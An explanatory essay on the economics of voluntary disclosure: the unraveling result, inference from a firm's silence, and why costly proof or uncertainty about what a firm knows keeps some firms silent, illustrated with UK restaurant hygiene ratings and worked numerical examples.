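# Voluntary disclosure, the unraveling result, and selective disclosure under threat of audit

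## What voluntary disclosure is and how audiences read it

Voluntary disclosure is a firm's release of information that the law does not require it to release. Economists and accounting scholars study it because the people who deal with a firm usually know less about it than its managers do. Buyers cannot see how durable a product is, investors cannot see next year's orders, and the public cannot see an AI company's safety tests of its models unless the company publishes them. The word "disclosure" has a narrower meaning in this literature than in ordinary speech. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a survey of the field, counts a seller's own statement as disclosure only if outsiders can independently verify it, which excludes most advertising. The practice predates the theory. The Chicago Board of Trade began grading wheat in 1848, and from 1894 a bureau set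 up by American fire insurers tested electrical fittings for a fee, which let makers of sound fittings set themselves apart.

Every version of the problem involves a firm that knows something about itself and an audience (buyers, investors, activists or regulators) that doesn't know it but decides the firm's price or reputation. The firm wants the highest possible price whatever the truth, while the audience wants the price to match the truth. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) gives the example of a company's officers pitching a new share issue with audited accounts, a forecast that their bankers have reviewed and an impressive demonstration of the technology. All of this may be accurate, but the investor still sees only what the officers chose to present.

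Restaurants in England are a useful running example. Since 2010 the Food Standards Agency, the food regulator for England, Wales and Northern Ireland, has run a scheme with local authorities in which inspectors rate food outlets from 0 (urgent improvement necessary) to 5 (very good). Wales has required outlets to display their ratings since 2013 and Northern Ireland since 2016, but in England owners can choose. In the autumn of 2025 the agency sent mystery shoppers to 448 English outlets. The rating was on display at 81% of outlets rated 5, 51% of those rated 4, 29% of those rated 3, and one of the 20 rated 2 or lower. The last two groups are small, but the difference from Wales is large, since 16 of the 19 lowest-rated outlets there displayed their rating.

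A customer outside an English takeaway with no hygiene rating in the window can infer something from the missing rating. She could look it up on the Food Standards Agency's website, but the theory of disclosure concerns customers who don't, and the many settings where no such website exists.

### Proof, talk, lies and silence

The owner of that takeaway has four options. She can prove a fact by displaying her current sticker, which anyone can compare with the agency's database. She can make a claim that nobody can check, such as that her staff care about cleanliness. She can lie by displaying a rating of 5 when her last inspection gave her a 2. Or she can say nothing.

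Some businesses do display false ratings. In a separate audit, the Food Standards Agency visited 413 English outlets with ratings of 0 to 2. Only 71 had a sticker on show, and 70 of those stickers did not match the database; about four in ten showed a 5. Most seem to date from an earlier, better inspection, so some owners may have been slow to replace them rather than dishonest, but customers are misled either way.

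Economists build separate models for these situations. Jiang's *Module 4*, a set of lecture slides from Duke University, sorts them by how freely a manager can misreport. In "cheap talk" models, the manager can say anything without penalty. In models of costly misreporting, he can depart from the truth but faces a penalty. In models of verifiable disclosure, whatever he says must be true, but he can withhold information. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2019), a laboratory study of how people send and read messages, also distinguishes between verifiable and unverifiable information. A sender can misreport unverifiable information. If the information is verifiable, the sender can conceal it but not misreport it.

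The theory in the following sections is about proof and silence. It leaves out claims that nobody can check, because a seller can make them whether or not they are true. If saying "we care about cleanliness" costs nothing and brings in customers, restaurants with clean and dirty kitchens will both say it, and customers will learn nothing from it. Such claims, known as cheap talk, can carry information when speaker and listener want partly the same thing, but not when a seller wants the highest price regardless of quality.

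The theory of voluntary disclosure assumes that firms do not lie. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981), one of the founding papers, describes a salesman who holds several pieces of data about his product. He may report or conceal any of them but not misreport them, either because a demonstration would expose him or because truth-in-advertising laws would punish him. This is a strong assumption, and the out-of-date stickers show how it fails when nobody compares the window with the database. It fits best where auditors, courts or public records make a specific false statement dangerous. There, it lets theorists isolate what a firm does when it will not lie but would rather not be candid.

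Even when lying is banned, the salesman in Milgrom's model can be as precise or as vague as he likes, so long as the truth lies somewhere within what he says. If he announces that a product "meets or exceeds" some standard, an alert buyer will suspect that it does not exceed the standard by much. The vaguest option is silence, which Fréchette and colleagues treat as a message that is neither true nor false. This makes silence attractive to a firm with something to hide, because nobody can prosecute a silent firm for a false statement. A firm with several facts can also prove the flattering ones and omit the others, which is called selective disclosure. When selective disclosure misleads people about a firm's environmental or social record, it is called greenwash.

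### What an audience can learn from silence

An audience can learn from a firm's silence, even though silence has no content, because some firms stay silent more often than others. It can do this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. The rule weights each possible explanation by how common it was to begin with and how often it would produce the evidence.

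Suppose half of all firms are good and worth 100 each, and half are bad and worth 0. Good firms stay silent one time in five, and bad firms always do. An audience that knows these figures should value a silent firm at about 17, because only one in six silent firms is good.

Counting is the easiest way in. Out of 100 firms, 50 are good, and 10 of those are silent. The other 50 are bad, and all 50 are silent. That makes 60 silent firms, of which 10 are good. In the notation of Bayes' rule:

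P(good | silent) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.1 / 0.6 = 1/6

A silent firm has a one-in-six chance of being good, so on average it is worth 100/6, or about 17. The audience would have paid 50 before it saw that the firm was silent.

The price falls further when fewer good firms stay silent. If half of the good firms had been silent, the silent group would have held 25 good firms and 50 bad ones, and the price would have been 33. If all of them had been silent, the price would have stayed at 50, because silence would not have distinguished good firms from bad ones. If none of them had been silent, any silent firm would certainly have been bad and worth nothing.

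The same calculation can be done for real restaurants. Outlets rated 0 to 2 make up only 3% of English food businesses, according to the Food Standards Agency, and 82% of them had no sticker up in the special audit. Among English outlets of every rating, 30% had no sticker. So out of 1,000 outlets, about 300 have no sticker, and roughly 25 of those have a low rating. A missing sticker therefore raises the chance that an outlet has a low rating from 3% to about 8%. The customer should be warier, but most outlets without a sticker are still rated 3 or higher. Some have practical reasons for not displaying one. Among English businesses that told the agency's telephone interviewers they did not display a rating, 26% said they had nowhere suitable to put the sticker and 18% said they had never received one.

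In Maricopa County, Arizona, silence was even weaker evidence of a poor grade. From October 2011, inspectors asked each restaurant manager, before starting the inspection, whether to post the resulting letter grade online. Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2016) collected the records up to March 2013 for *Incomplete Disclosure*. Only 58% of inspections led to a posted grade, and 49% of the restaurants that declined would have received an A. The county published the detailed findings on its website either way, so diners could work out a missing grade. Among the A restaurants, those with better records were less likely to post, which Bederson and colleagues interpret as confident restaurants declining to join the eager ones.

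### Equilibrium

The example with the 100 firms doesn't explain why any good firm would stay silent, since a good firm that proves its worth gets 100 and a silent firm gets 17.

Georgiadis's lecture notes on information economics, *Module 13*, explain that a good firm may stay silent because it does not know its own quality. Suppose four firms in five know their value and the fifth knows no more than its buyers. Good firms that know their value prove it, and bad firms that know theirs keep quiet. Firms that do not know their value have nothing to disclose, so they also keep quiet, and half of them are good. Good firms are therefore silent one time in five and bad firms always are, as in the example. Competition among buyers drives the price of a silent firm to the average value of silent firms, which is 17.

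No one in this example gains by acting differently. A good firm that knows its value discloses, because it gets 100 by disclosing and only 17 by staying silent. A bad firm that knows its value stays silent and gets 17, since disclosing would bring it 0. Buyers pay 17 for silent firms, which are worth 17 on average, so they don't overpay overall. Economists call this an equilibrium because each side does the best it can given what the other side does, and the audience's beliefs about silent firms match how firms behave.

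Both halves of the definition are needed. If buyers believed that a firm's silence was uninformative, they would offer silent firms the overall average of 50. Good firms with proof would still disclose, since 100 beats 50, so the buyers would be paying 50 for silent firms worth 17 on average. Their offer is sensible given their belief, but the belief is false, and they would eventually learn this from their losses.

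Milgrom states the definition formally for his salesman and buyer. The buyer purchases the amount that is best for her given what she concludes from the report, the salesman makes the truthful report that sells the most given how she will respond, and her conclusions are consistent with how he actually reports. Milgrom also requires the buyer to respond sensibly to any report the salesman could make, including those he does not make. Without this requirement, there would be an equilibrium in which the buyer ignores every report and the salesman, knowing this, never reports anything useful. Neither would gain by changing course alone, but the outcome is odd because a buyer who was handed solid proof of quality would surely use it. If the buyer responds sensibly and can tell that the salesman is holding something back, she assumes the worst about whatever is missing, which is the starting point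 of the unraveling argument.

Real audiences may not interpret silence as the equilibrium predicts. Dranove and Jin list rational expectations about silent sellers among the conditions for the classic unraveling result. They suggest that hospital patients may keep believing their own doctors are above average, no matter what the doctors leave unpublished.

The informed probability, θ, is the chance, as the audience sees it, that the firm knows the fact in question. In the example, θ is 0.8. A silent firm has an excuse only when the audience doubts that every firm knows its value. Silence then looks the same as ignorance, as *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) puts the established view.

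The other is prior reputation, r, the probability the audience assigns, before any report, to a firm's activity having turned out well. In the example r is one half. If r rises to nine in ten and everyone behaves as before, 90 of 100 firms are good. Of those, 18 are silent, as are all 10 bad firms. A silent firm is then good with probability 18/28 and worth about 64, up from 17. A firm with a good reputation can therefore stay silent in circumstances where a firm with a middling one cannot, which will matter a great deal once activists start looking into what firms leave out.

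In Wales, where the law requires food outlets to show their rating, 95% do. In England, where display is voluntary, 70% do, and those that don't include most of the kitchens a customer would want to avoid. Much of what firms know about themselves is not covered by a law like the Welsh one, and for that information audiences depend on what firms choose to reveal. When do firms disclose even though they could stay silent?

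## The unraveling argument

Firms disclose when they expect silence to leave them worse off than disclosure would. Under the right conditions, this is true of every firm except the worst, so the audience learns every firm's information even though no law requires disclosure. Economists call this the unraveling result.

### Five qualities

Suppose a product comes in five equally common qualities, worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to buyers. Each seller knows the quality of its product and can prove it for free. Buyers cannot see quality, and they pay what they expect the product to be worth.

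If every seller stays silent, buyers pay the average value, which is 3. Sellers whose products are worth 4 or 5 can get those prices by proving the value, so they disclose. If only the sellers of products worth 1, 2 and 3 stay silent, buyers pay 2, so the seller of the product worth 3 does better by disclosing. If only the sellers of products worth 1 and 2 stay silent, buyers pay 1.5, so the seller of the product worth 2 does better by disclosing too.

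| Qualities staying silent | Price of a silent product | Sellers who gain by proving their quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | none |

A seller whose product has quality 1 receives a price of 1 whether or not it discloses, because buyers infer its exact quality from silence.

The same reasoning works when quality can take any value. In Jiang's version, firms' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If all firms are silent, a silent firm's price is 1/2. Firms worth more than 1/2 then disclose, which lowers the price of the remaining silent firms to 1/4. Firms worth more than 1/4 disclose next, and the price falls to 1/8, and so on. The price never reaches zero, so a proper proof can't rely on these rounds.

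Buyers cannot tell silent firms apart, so they pay the same price for all of them. A firm worth more than that price discloses and a firm worth less does not. The silent firms must therefore be those below some threshold t, and a firm worth exactly t must be indifferent, which means that the price of silence equals t. But firms between 0 and t are worth t/2 on average, and that is what buyers will pay. Both things can be true only if

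t = t/2,

which holds only when t is 0. With a threshold of 0.6, for example, silence would be worth 0.3, and a firm worth 0.59 could nearly double its price by speaking. The values need not be evenly spread, either. In any group of firms with different values the average is below the best, so the best firm in a silent group always wants to leave it.

### An equilibrium, not a sequence

In the model, all the firms choose at once, each anticipating how buyers will treat silence, so the seller of a 2 does not have to wait for the seller of a 3. The rounds in the table only eliminate wrong guesses about who stays silent. Dranove and Jin describe the process as a sequence in which the best firm discloses first and the others follow, and the name "unraveling" also suggests this order.

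The unraveling result does not predict that good firms disclose earlier than mediocre ones, or how long a new market takes to reach full disclosure. If only half the firms in a market have disclosed, either buyers and sellers have not yet settled into equilibrium or one of the argument's conditions does not hold. The share of firms that have disclosed does not measure how far unraveling has progressed.

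Milgrom's proof contains no rounds at all. His salesman holds some data, x, and could always report exactly x. Whatever he reports instead must sell at least as much, or he would not choose it. Since the buyer purchases more when she expects higher quality, her estimate after his report must be at least as high as it would be if she saw the data:

E[quality | x] ≤ E[quality | the report he makes when he holds x], for every x.

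No product is undervalued. Averaged over all the data the salesman might hold, the buyer's valuation equals the average quality of all products, because in equilibrium the buyer is correct on average. Since the valuation is never below the quality and the two have the same average, they must be equal. So no product is overvalued either, and the salesman's report contains everything that matters to the buyer. A bad product can sell for more than it is worth only if buyers confuse it with a better one, and the seller of the better one can always prove the difference.

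*From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) distinguishes two claims in the unraveling argument. The first is that full disclosure is an equilibrium, because an audience that assumes the worst about anything concealed makes concealment unprofitable. The second is that it is the only equilibrium, because in every group of firms that pools together, some firm would strictly prefer to separate from the group. The second claim needs stronger conditions, and most of the recent theoretical work is about cases where it fails.

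### Where the argument came from

The reasoning resembles that of Akerlof's 1970 "lemons" model of the used car market. Buyers pay a price that reflects average quality, so owners of good cars keep them, the average falls, and more owners withdraw. Viscusi (1978), in *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification*, asked what happens if sellers of above-average quality can get a certificate instead of leaving. Using examples from the labor market, he found that certification "unravels from the top down". The same fall in the average that can destroy Akerlof's market leads sellers in Viscusi's to reveal their quality.

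Grossman and Hart (1980), in *Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids*, studied the question in company takeovers, along with the laws on what a bidder must reveal. Dranove and Jin credit them with showing that when disclosure is costly, only firms above some quality disclose. This is the best-known exception to the unraveling result, and it is about as old as the result. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, then made the argument for a seller who knows more than its customers and can prove what it knows for free. He also considered warranties, which let a seller back a claim about quality that nobody can check at the time of sale.

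Milgrom's article came out in the same year. Jiang describes the two discoveries as independent, and Milgrom noted that his argument was essentially the one in a 1980 working paper by Grossman, with a slightly different definition of equilibrium. Milgrom added a general way of ranking news as more or less favorable and a precise account of how the audience thinks.

His term for the buyer's habit of assuming the worst is "extreme skepticism". She treats "at least 3" as a 3, so a seller with a 4 or a 5 does better to state the exact number. In equilibrium she is correct, because a seller with something better to show would have shown it. If even the worst firm discloses, no firm is silent in equilibrium, so Bayes' rule does not determine what buyers would believe about a silent firm. Full disclosure is then an equilibrium only if buyers would assume the worst about such a firm.

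Milgrom also looked at a buyer who can take in only some of the evidence. Suppose the salesman has ten test results and she has time for three. In one equilibrium, he shows the three best and she assumes that the other seven are no better than the worst of those three. If he shows only two, she assumes the other eight are as bad as possible. She isn't fooled, but she loses information, because she can't distinguish products with the same top three results even if their other results are very different.

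In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Milgrom and Roberts asked how much an audience has to know for unraveling to work, and whether competition between informed parties can make up for what the audience doesn't know. They found that one interested party may be enough to bring out the truth if the decision maker understands that party's motives and knows what kinds of facts exist. If the decision maker lacks that understanding, competition is not generally enough.

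### Six premises

The unraveling result depends on six premises:

1. The firm can prove the facts.
2. Proof is free.
3. The audience knows that the firm is informed.
4. The audience draws the inference from silence.
5. Everyone agrees which news is good.
6. The audience's response moves smoothly with its belief.

The unraveling argument assumes that proof is free and that everyone knows the firm is informed. Economists relaxed these two assumptions first, because decent firms have a reason to stay silent if proof costs money or if they can plausibly claim ignorance. Milgrom saw the second problem himself. In his model, the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", which he called an extreme assumption. Whether real audiences infer bad news from silence, and whether they agree on what counts as good news, are largely questions for experiments and market data.

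Unraveling also requires proof precise enough to distinguish each quality from those below it. Suppose the only certificate available in the five-quality market reads "quality 3 or better". The sellers of 3, 4 and 5 all display it and all get 4, the average of the three, because the seller of a 5 cannot prove that its product is better than a 3 or 4. Escudé (2024), in *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, cites several models in which partial proof stops unraveling when the firm's information is fixed in advance. In his own model, the firm secretly chooses what to learn, then reveals everything it has learned, provided it can prove something better than what the audience already believed. De and Nabar claimed in 1991 that imperfect certificates rule out a full separation of good products from bad, but *Separating Equilibria with Imperfect Certification* gives an equilibrium with full separation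 once the model includes the buyers' decision whether to buy.

Dranove and Jin's list of assumptions is longer, and includes that sellers are not strategic rivals and that buyers already know the range of quality on the market. On rivalry, they cite a 2008 model by Board in which two competing firms may both stay silent even though disclosure is free, because revealing their qualities would start a price war that costs more than a poor reputation. If buyers don't know the range of quality, one firm's disclosure can be bad news about the whole industry. Dranove and Jin use this point, from Milgrom and Roberts, to explain why no cigarette maker wanted to discuss long-term harm, even if its own cigarettes were less harmful than others.

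The five-quality example also assumes that a firm profits when buyers know its quality. Ali and colleagues study cases where the informed party does not benefit from being known. A shopper who proves to a monopolist exactly how much she values a product will be charged that amount, so she gains nothing from the sale. She therefore has no reason to leave a group of shoppers whom the seller can't tell apart, and the group need not break up. Ali and colleagues show that outcomes in such settings can range from full disclosure to none.

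### Buyers who say only yes or no

Milgrom's buyer can purchase any quantity, so a slightly better opinion of the product always leads to a slightly larger purchase. Many other decisions are all-or-nothing, such as whether a regulator licenses a product or whether a hospital signs a contract.

Suppose qualities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a buyer accepts whenever she expects a quality of at least 0.4. If every seller stays silent, she expects the average, 0.5, and accepts them all. A seller with quality 0.9 could prove it but would be accepted anyway. A seller with quality 0.1 has even less reason to disclose, because the buyer would then reject it. No seller gains by disclosing, and the buyer's belief about silent sellers is correct.

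Full disclosure is an equilibrium here too. If the buyer treats silence as bad news and refuses silent sellers, every seller with quality of 0.4 or above will prove it. The rest stay silent and average 0.2, so she is right to refuse them. She prefers this outcome to the one where every seller is silent. If accepting a seller earns her the product's quality minus 0.4, she makes an average of 0.18 per seller with disclosure and 0.10 without it. But nothing in the theory ensures that the sellers and the buyer will settle on the outcome she prefers.

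An audience that would refuse without evidence can also accept more than it would if it knew the truth. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova 2022) gives the example of a judge and a prosecutor. Defendants' degrees of guilt are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the judge wants to convict those at 0.7 or higher, who make up 30% of the total. The prosecutor knows each defendant's guilt and may be vague but not false. When a defendant's guilt is 0.4 or more, he says only that it is at least 0.4. Half of these defendants meet the judge's standard, which is just enough for her to convict. She therefore convicts 60% of all defendants, twice as many as she would if she were fully informed.

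The prosecutor has no reason to say anything else, since he already gets a conviction in each of these cases. In the other 40% he can't make the statement without lying. Titova shows that an outcome of such a yes-or-no game is an equilibrium if it meets two conditions. First, the judge must convict everyone she would convict if she knew everything, because otherwise the prosecutor would prove those cases. Second, convicting the defendants she does convict must leave her no worse off on average than acquitting them. Full disclosure meets both conditions and is the prosecutor's worst equilibrium. The 60% outcome is his best, and it matches what he could achieve if he could commit in advance to any scheme for reporting evidence. The vague statement works here because there are many degrees of guilt. If defendants were simply guilty or innocent and 30% were guilty, the only vague statement would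 be that a defendant might be either, and the judge would acquit.

When the buyer has three options, one statement can cover two separate ranges of quality. In *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang 2026), a buyer can take nothing, a product, or the product with an add-on. Quality is again spread evenly from 0 to 1. She buys the product if she expects a quality of at least 1/2 and includes the add-on if she expects at least 3/4. The seller earns 1 from the full package and 0.5 from the product alone. In his best equilibrium, he sells the product alone when quality is between about 0.31 and 0.69. He sells the full package when quality is above 0.69 or between 0.25 and 0.31, making the same statement in both cases. The buyer knows this, but the average quality across the two ranges is exactly 3/4, so she buys the package. The seller earns 0.56 on average, compared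 with 0.375 under full disclosure.

The pressure to disclose remains, though. If the seller earns 0.6 from the product alone, he would like to put every quality from about 0.17 to 0.83 in the middle group. This fails because a seller with a quality of 0.8 would prove it and sell the full package. In the seller's best equilibrium, the middle group stops at 3/4. Shishkin and colleagues find that the same market can support full disclosure, the seller's favorite outcome and every level of profit in between.

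Sellers are unlikely to announce that quality is either mediocre or excellent, so the three-answer example is better read as a limit on what they could conceal than as a forecast. The yes-or-no case is more realistic, but it depends on a single cutoff. If many buyers have different cutoffs, a slightly better opinion of the product always wins a few more of them, so total sales rise smoothly with reputation and the original argument applies again. The yes-or-no problem therefore matters most when a single judge, regulator or large customer makes the decision.

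### Should the law require disclosure?

If all six premises hold, firms would reveal everything that buyers did not already know, even if no law required it. Dranove and Jin conclude that costly mandates would therefore be inefficient and unnecessary.

Businesses have not always acted as if they expected unraveling. In 1998 the National Restaurant Association strongly opposed a requirement that restaurants in Los Angeles County display their hygiene grades. The association would have had little reason to object if all but the worst restaurants were going to reveal their grades anyway. It may have had other objections, such as the fairness of the inspections, but its opposition suggests that many members expected to do better if disclosure stayed voluntary. Dranove and Jin observe that restaurants have not usually disclosed their hygiene reports until regulation forced them to.

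The failure of one of the argument's premises does not by itself justify a disclosure mandate, because different failures call for different remedies. When firms stay silent only because disclosure is expensive, a mandate makes them spend more on proof than it is worth to society, as Jovanovic showed in 1982. When an audience with a single cutoff is accepting everyone, a mandate can help that audience a good deal. In the example with the cutoff of 0.4, the buyer would get its preferred outcome, and sellers below 0.4 would lose their sales. Mandates can also distort the behavior being measured. Dranove and Jin cite evidence that published report cards encouraged hospitals to avoid the sickest patients.

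The unraveling argument has also supported laws that restrict disclosure. If people with good news will always prove it, a right to keep a fact private does little for those with bad news, because insurers and employers will infer the bad news from their silence. Ali and colleagues connect this worry to the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, the 2008 US law that barred health insurers from basing contracts on genetic test results. Their own analysis makes the case for such a ban less clear. A customer who proves her exact risk to a monopoly insurer gets a contract that leaves her no better off than being uninsured, so she has no strong reason to reveal everything and unraveling need not occur. Depending on the equilibrium, customers can be better or worse off than if they could not disclose at all.

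## Why some firms stay silent: the cost of proof and doubt about what they know

The bureau that tested electrical fittings for American fire insurers in the 1890s charged the makers a fee. The unraveling argument leaves out such fees, and it also leaves out makers who have no result to show because their fittings were never tested. If either is present, some firms stay silent in equilibrium, and buyers can no longer conclude that a silent firm is the worst.

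### When proof costs money

Jovanovic (1982, *Truthful Disclosure of Information*) and Verrecchia (1983, on discretionary disclosure) asked what happens when a firm loses something by disclosing. Jovanovic wrote about the quality of goods and Verrecchia about a manager with news that affects his company's share price, but their reasoning is much the same.

Suppose again that quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that each firm knows its own. Proving it now costs c. A firm worth x keeps x − c if it discloses, and gets the price of a silent firm if it doesn't. Better firms gain more from disclosing, so the silent firms are those below some threshold t. They are worth t/2 on average, and a firm exactly at the threshold must be indifferent:

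t − c = t/2, so t = 2c.

When c is zero, the only solution is t = 0, so every firm discloses. When c is 0.1, the bottom fifth of firms stay silent and sell for 0.1 each, their average value. A firm worth 0.15 is underpriced at 0.1, but it would keep only 0.05 after paying for proof, so it stays silent too.

Unraveling stops at this point because the best silent firm would no longer gain enough from disclosing to cover the cost. If the silent firms' values run from 0 to t, the best firm is worth t/2 more than the average, so it can raise its price by t/2 by disclosing. This gain shrinks each time the best firms leave the group.

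| Cost of proof | Firms that stay silent | Price of a silent firm | Spending on proof, averaged over all firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | bottom 10% | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| 0.1 | bottom 20% | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | bottom 50% | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.4 | bottom 80% | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 or more | all | 0.50 | 0 |

At a cost of 0.5, a firm worth 1 keeps 0.5 by disclosing, the same as it gets if every firm stays silent. Smith's Stanford teaching slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, give the general rule that no firm discloses if the cost is at least the difference between the highest possible value and the average.

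The share of firms that stay silent depends on the cost of proof relative to how much firms' values differ, so a small cost silences many firms only when their values are close together. If values ran from 0 to 10 and proof still cost 0.1, the threshold would still be 0.2, but only 2% of firms would fall below it. Verrecchia's version assumes that values follow a bell curve, and Jiang's Duke slides give an equation in which the share of silent firms depends only on the cost divided by the standard deviation.

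The cost of disclosure can also change over time, which Zhu's slides on *Verrecchia (1983)* connect to delays in companies' reporting of accounting numbers. If disclosure is costly because it gives away secrets, the cost may fall as the secrets get older. If it drops from 0.2 to 0.1, the threshold drops from 0.4 to 0.2, and a firm worth 0.3 that had been silent reports its news late.

### Who gains from costly disclosure

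If no firm disclosed, each would sell for 0.5. When firms can buy proof for 0.1, those worth more than 0.6 end up with more than 0.5, and the rest end up with less. A firm worth 0.9 keeps 0.8 after paying for proof. A firm worth 0.5 also pays and keeps 0.4, because it would sell for only 0.1 if it stayed silent.

Averaged over the whole market, the firms above 0.6 gain 0.08 and the firms below lose 0.16. Half of that loss goes to the better firms. The other half is spent on proof, since 80% of firms pay 0.1 each, an average of 0.08 per firm. Buyers are no better off, because they pay what the goods are worth on average with or without disclosure.

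Jovanovic concluded that a free market produces more disclosure than is good for society, and that the government should subsidize sales without disclosure. In the example, paying each silent firm 0.4 would be enough to end disclosure. If everyone were silent, each firm would receive 0.5 from the buyer and 0.4 from the government, and even a firm worth 1 would have no reason to spend 0.1 on proof. A tax of 0.4 on every firm would cover the payments and leave each with 0.5. A law requiring all firms to disclose would instead raise spending on proof from 0.08 to 0.1.

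In this calculation, information changes only prices. If customers use hygiene ratings to avoid food poisoning, the ratings are worth some expense. Jovanovic reached the same conclusion for information that has more than private value, but warned that his results seemed to depend on special features of the model, especially the assumption that nobody can misrepresent anything.

Before learning its own quality, a firm would prefer to be unable to disclose. Smith argues that this is in shareholders' interests, because voluntary disclosure doesn't change a firm's price on average, so its cost is a pure loss. In the example, a firm that doesn't yet know its quality expects to end up with 0.42 if it will be free to disclose and 0.5 if it won't. But a promise to stay silent is hard to keep, because a firm that turns out to be worth 0.9 will want to break it.

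### Fees, secrets and lawsuits

The simplest disclosure cost is a tester's fee. A firm may also lose by telling its competitors something useful, which accountants call a proprietary cost. Smith lists cases where managers clearly had the information, so ignorance could not explain their silence. For example, companies redact parts of the contracts they must file with the US securities regulator, and managers on conference calls with investors sometimes refuse to answer questions about amounts of money, locations or dates.

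Testing fees and revealed secrets affect welfare differently. A fee pays for a tester's time, which is wasted if the test only moves money between sellers. A firm can still use a secret after a competitor learns it, and the competitor may make a better or cheaper product with it, so the firm's loss can be a gain for customers.

The cost of disclosure can also depend on the news, because competitors react to it. If a company finds a cheaper way to make its product and can announce this without revealing the method, the news raises its share price and discourages rivals. News that demand for the product is growing also raises the share price but attracts rivals. Smith describes a 1990 model by Darrough and Stoughton with one established firm and one possible entrant. When the entrant is likely to come in anyway, because the market looks promising or entry is cheap, the established firm has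 little to protect and unraveling occurs. When entry is expensive or the market looks poor, the entrant's decision depends on what the firm reveals, and the firm may say nothing. In a model that Wagenhofer published the same year, a firm may disclose only moderately good news, since bad news lowers its share price and very good news provokes a rival.

Legal exposure can raise or lower the cost of disclosure, c. A published test report may give a plaintiff evidence, but investors may sue a company that withholds bad news. In the second case, disclosure saves the firm money, so c is negative.

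### Who pays for the check

In all these models the firm bears the cost of disclosure, and firms with good news are the ones that choose to bear it. In other settings the audience pays. Townsend's 1979 theory of costly state verification has a borrower who knows how much his business earned and a lender who can find out only by paying for an inspection. Unlike firms in the disclosure models, the borrower can lie. The best contract in Townsend's model resembles ordinary debt. The borrower owes a fixed sum, and the lender inspects only if the borrower claims he can't pay it. The lender therefore pays to check bad news, whereas firms in Jovanovic's market pay to prove good news. An English takeaway that hired its own hygiene inspector would be like one of Jovanovic's firms, and a council that inspects takeaways at public expense is closer to Townsend's lender.

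Neither theory deals with facts that nobody can check at any price, but such facts can be treated as having an infinite cost of proof. If the cost is infinite for every firm, all of them stay silent, buyers pay the average of 0.5, and silence doesn't lower their estimate of a firm's quality. If the cost is infinite for some firms and zero for others, firms that could prove their quality can hide among those that can't.

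### Hiding among firms that know nothing

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, sought to explain why managers were reluctant to publish forecasts of annual earnings. Managers were commonly believed to hold forecasts that would move the share price if released but would not affect future earnings. Competitors could not use such forecasts against the firm, so the need to protect secrets did not explain the reluctance. In Dye's model, investors are unsure whether the manager has the information, and a manager who doesn't have it cannot prove that. Jung and Kwon (1988) developed the model further.

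Suppose proof is free and quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, but each firm knows its quality only with the informed probability θ. The silent firms are of two kinds. A share 1 − θ of all firms know nothing, and these are worth 1/2 on average. A share θt know that their quality is below the threshold t, and these are worth t/2 on average. The price of a silent firm is the average over both:

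price of silence = [(1 − θ) × 1/2 + θt × t/2] / [(1 − θ) + θt].

Since disclosure is free, a firm at the threshold is indifferent when this price equals t. Setting the two equal and collecting terms gives

θt² + 2(1 − θ)t − (1 − θ) = 0,

and the positive solution is

t = √(1 − θ) / (1 + √(1 − θ)).

At θ = 0.75, the square root is 0.5 and the threshold is 1/3. Out of 100 firms, 25 don't know their value and are worth 1/2 on average. Another 25 know they are worth less than 1/3, and average 1/6. Buyers can't tell these 50 firms apart, so they pay 1/3 for each, the average of 1/2 and 1/6. The other 50 firms prove their quality.

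| Chance that a firm knows its quality (θ) | Threshold | Share of all firms that are silent | Share of silent firms that are hiding something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.90 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

The share of silent firms is exactly √(1 − θ), so even a little doubt about whether firms have the information keeps many of them silent. If one firm in a hundred is ignorant, ten are silent, and nine of those are hiding bad news. For only one firm in a hundred to be silent, only one in 10,000 could be ignorant. A rule that convinces the audience that nearly all firms have the information therefore still leaves many firms silent, unless "nearly all" is very close to all.

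Ignorant firms lose money because buyers cannot tell them apart from firms hiding bad news. At θ = 0.75, both sell for 1/3, although on average the ignorant firms are worth 1/2 and the firms with bad news are worth 1/6. Firms that disclose sell for exactly what they are worth. No money is wasted, since proof is free.

Jiang describes the audience as giving silent firms some benefit of the doubt, but Smith notes, citing 2011 work by Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer, that the equilibrium threshold is the one that makes the price of silent firms as low as possible. At θ = 0.75, the threshold and the price are both 1/3. If informed firms used a threshold of 0.2 or 0.5 instead, silent firms would be worth 0.35 on average.

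The equilibrium is also unique. If there were two with different prices for silence, every firm would do at least as well in the one with the higher price, and the silent firms would do strictly better, so the average price over all firms would be higher there. But buyers are right on average in any equilibrium, so that average must be 1/2 in both.

Doubt about whether a firm knows its value cannot, by itself, keep a firm silent if it knows it is above average. Investors price a silent firm between the average value of uninformed firms and the lower average of firms hiding bad news, so an above-average firm gains by proving its value. The cost of proof can keep above-average firms silent. At a cost of 0.4, for example, firms worth up to 0.8 stay silent. So if firms withhold mildly good news, doubt about what they know is not the whole reason.

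In Dye's model, the disclosure threshold rises when investors expect better news, because they then value a silent firm more highly. If every possible value goes up by 0.2, the threshold also goes up by 0.2 and the same share of firms disclose. Smith uses this to question studies that expect more profitable companies to disclose more. If investors already know that a company is profitable, the theory gives no reason for it to disclose more.

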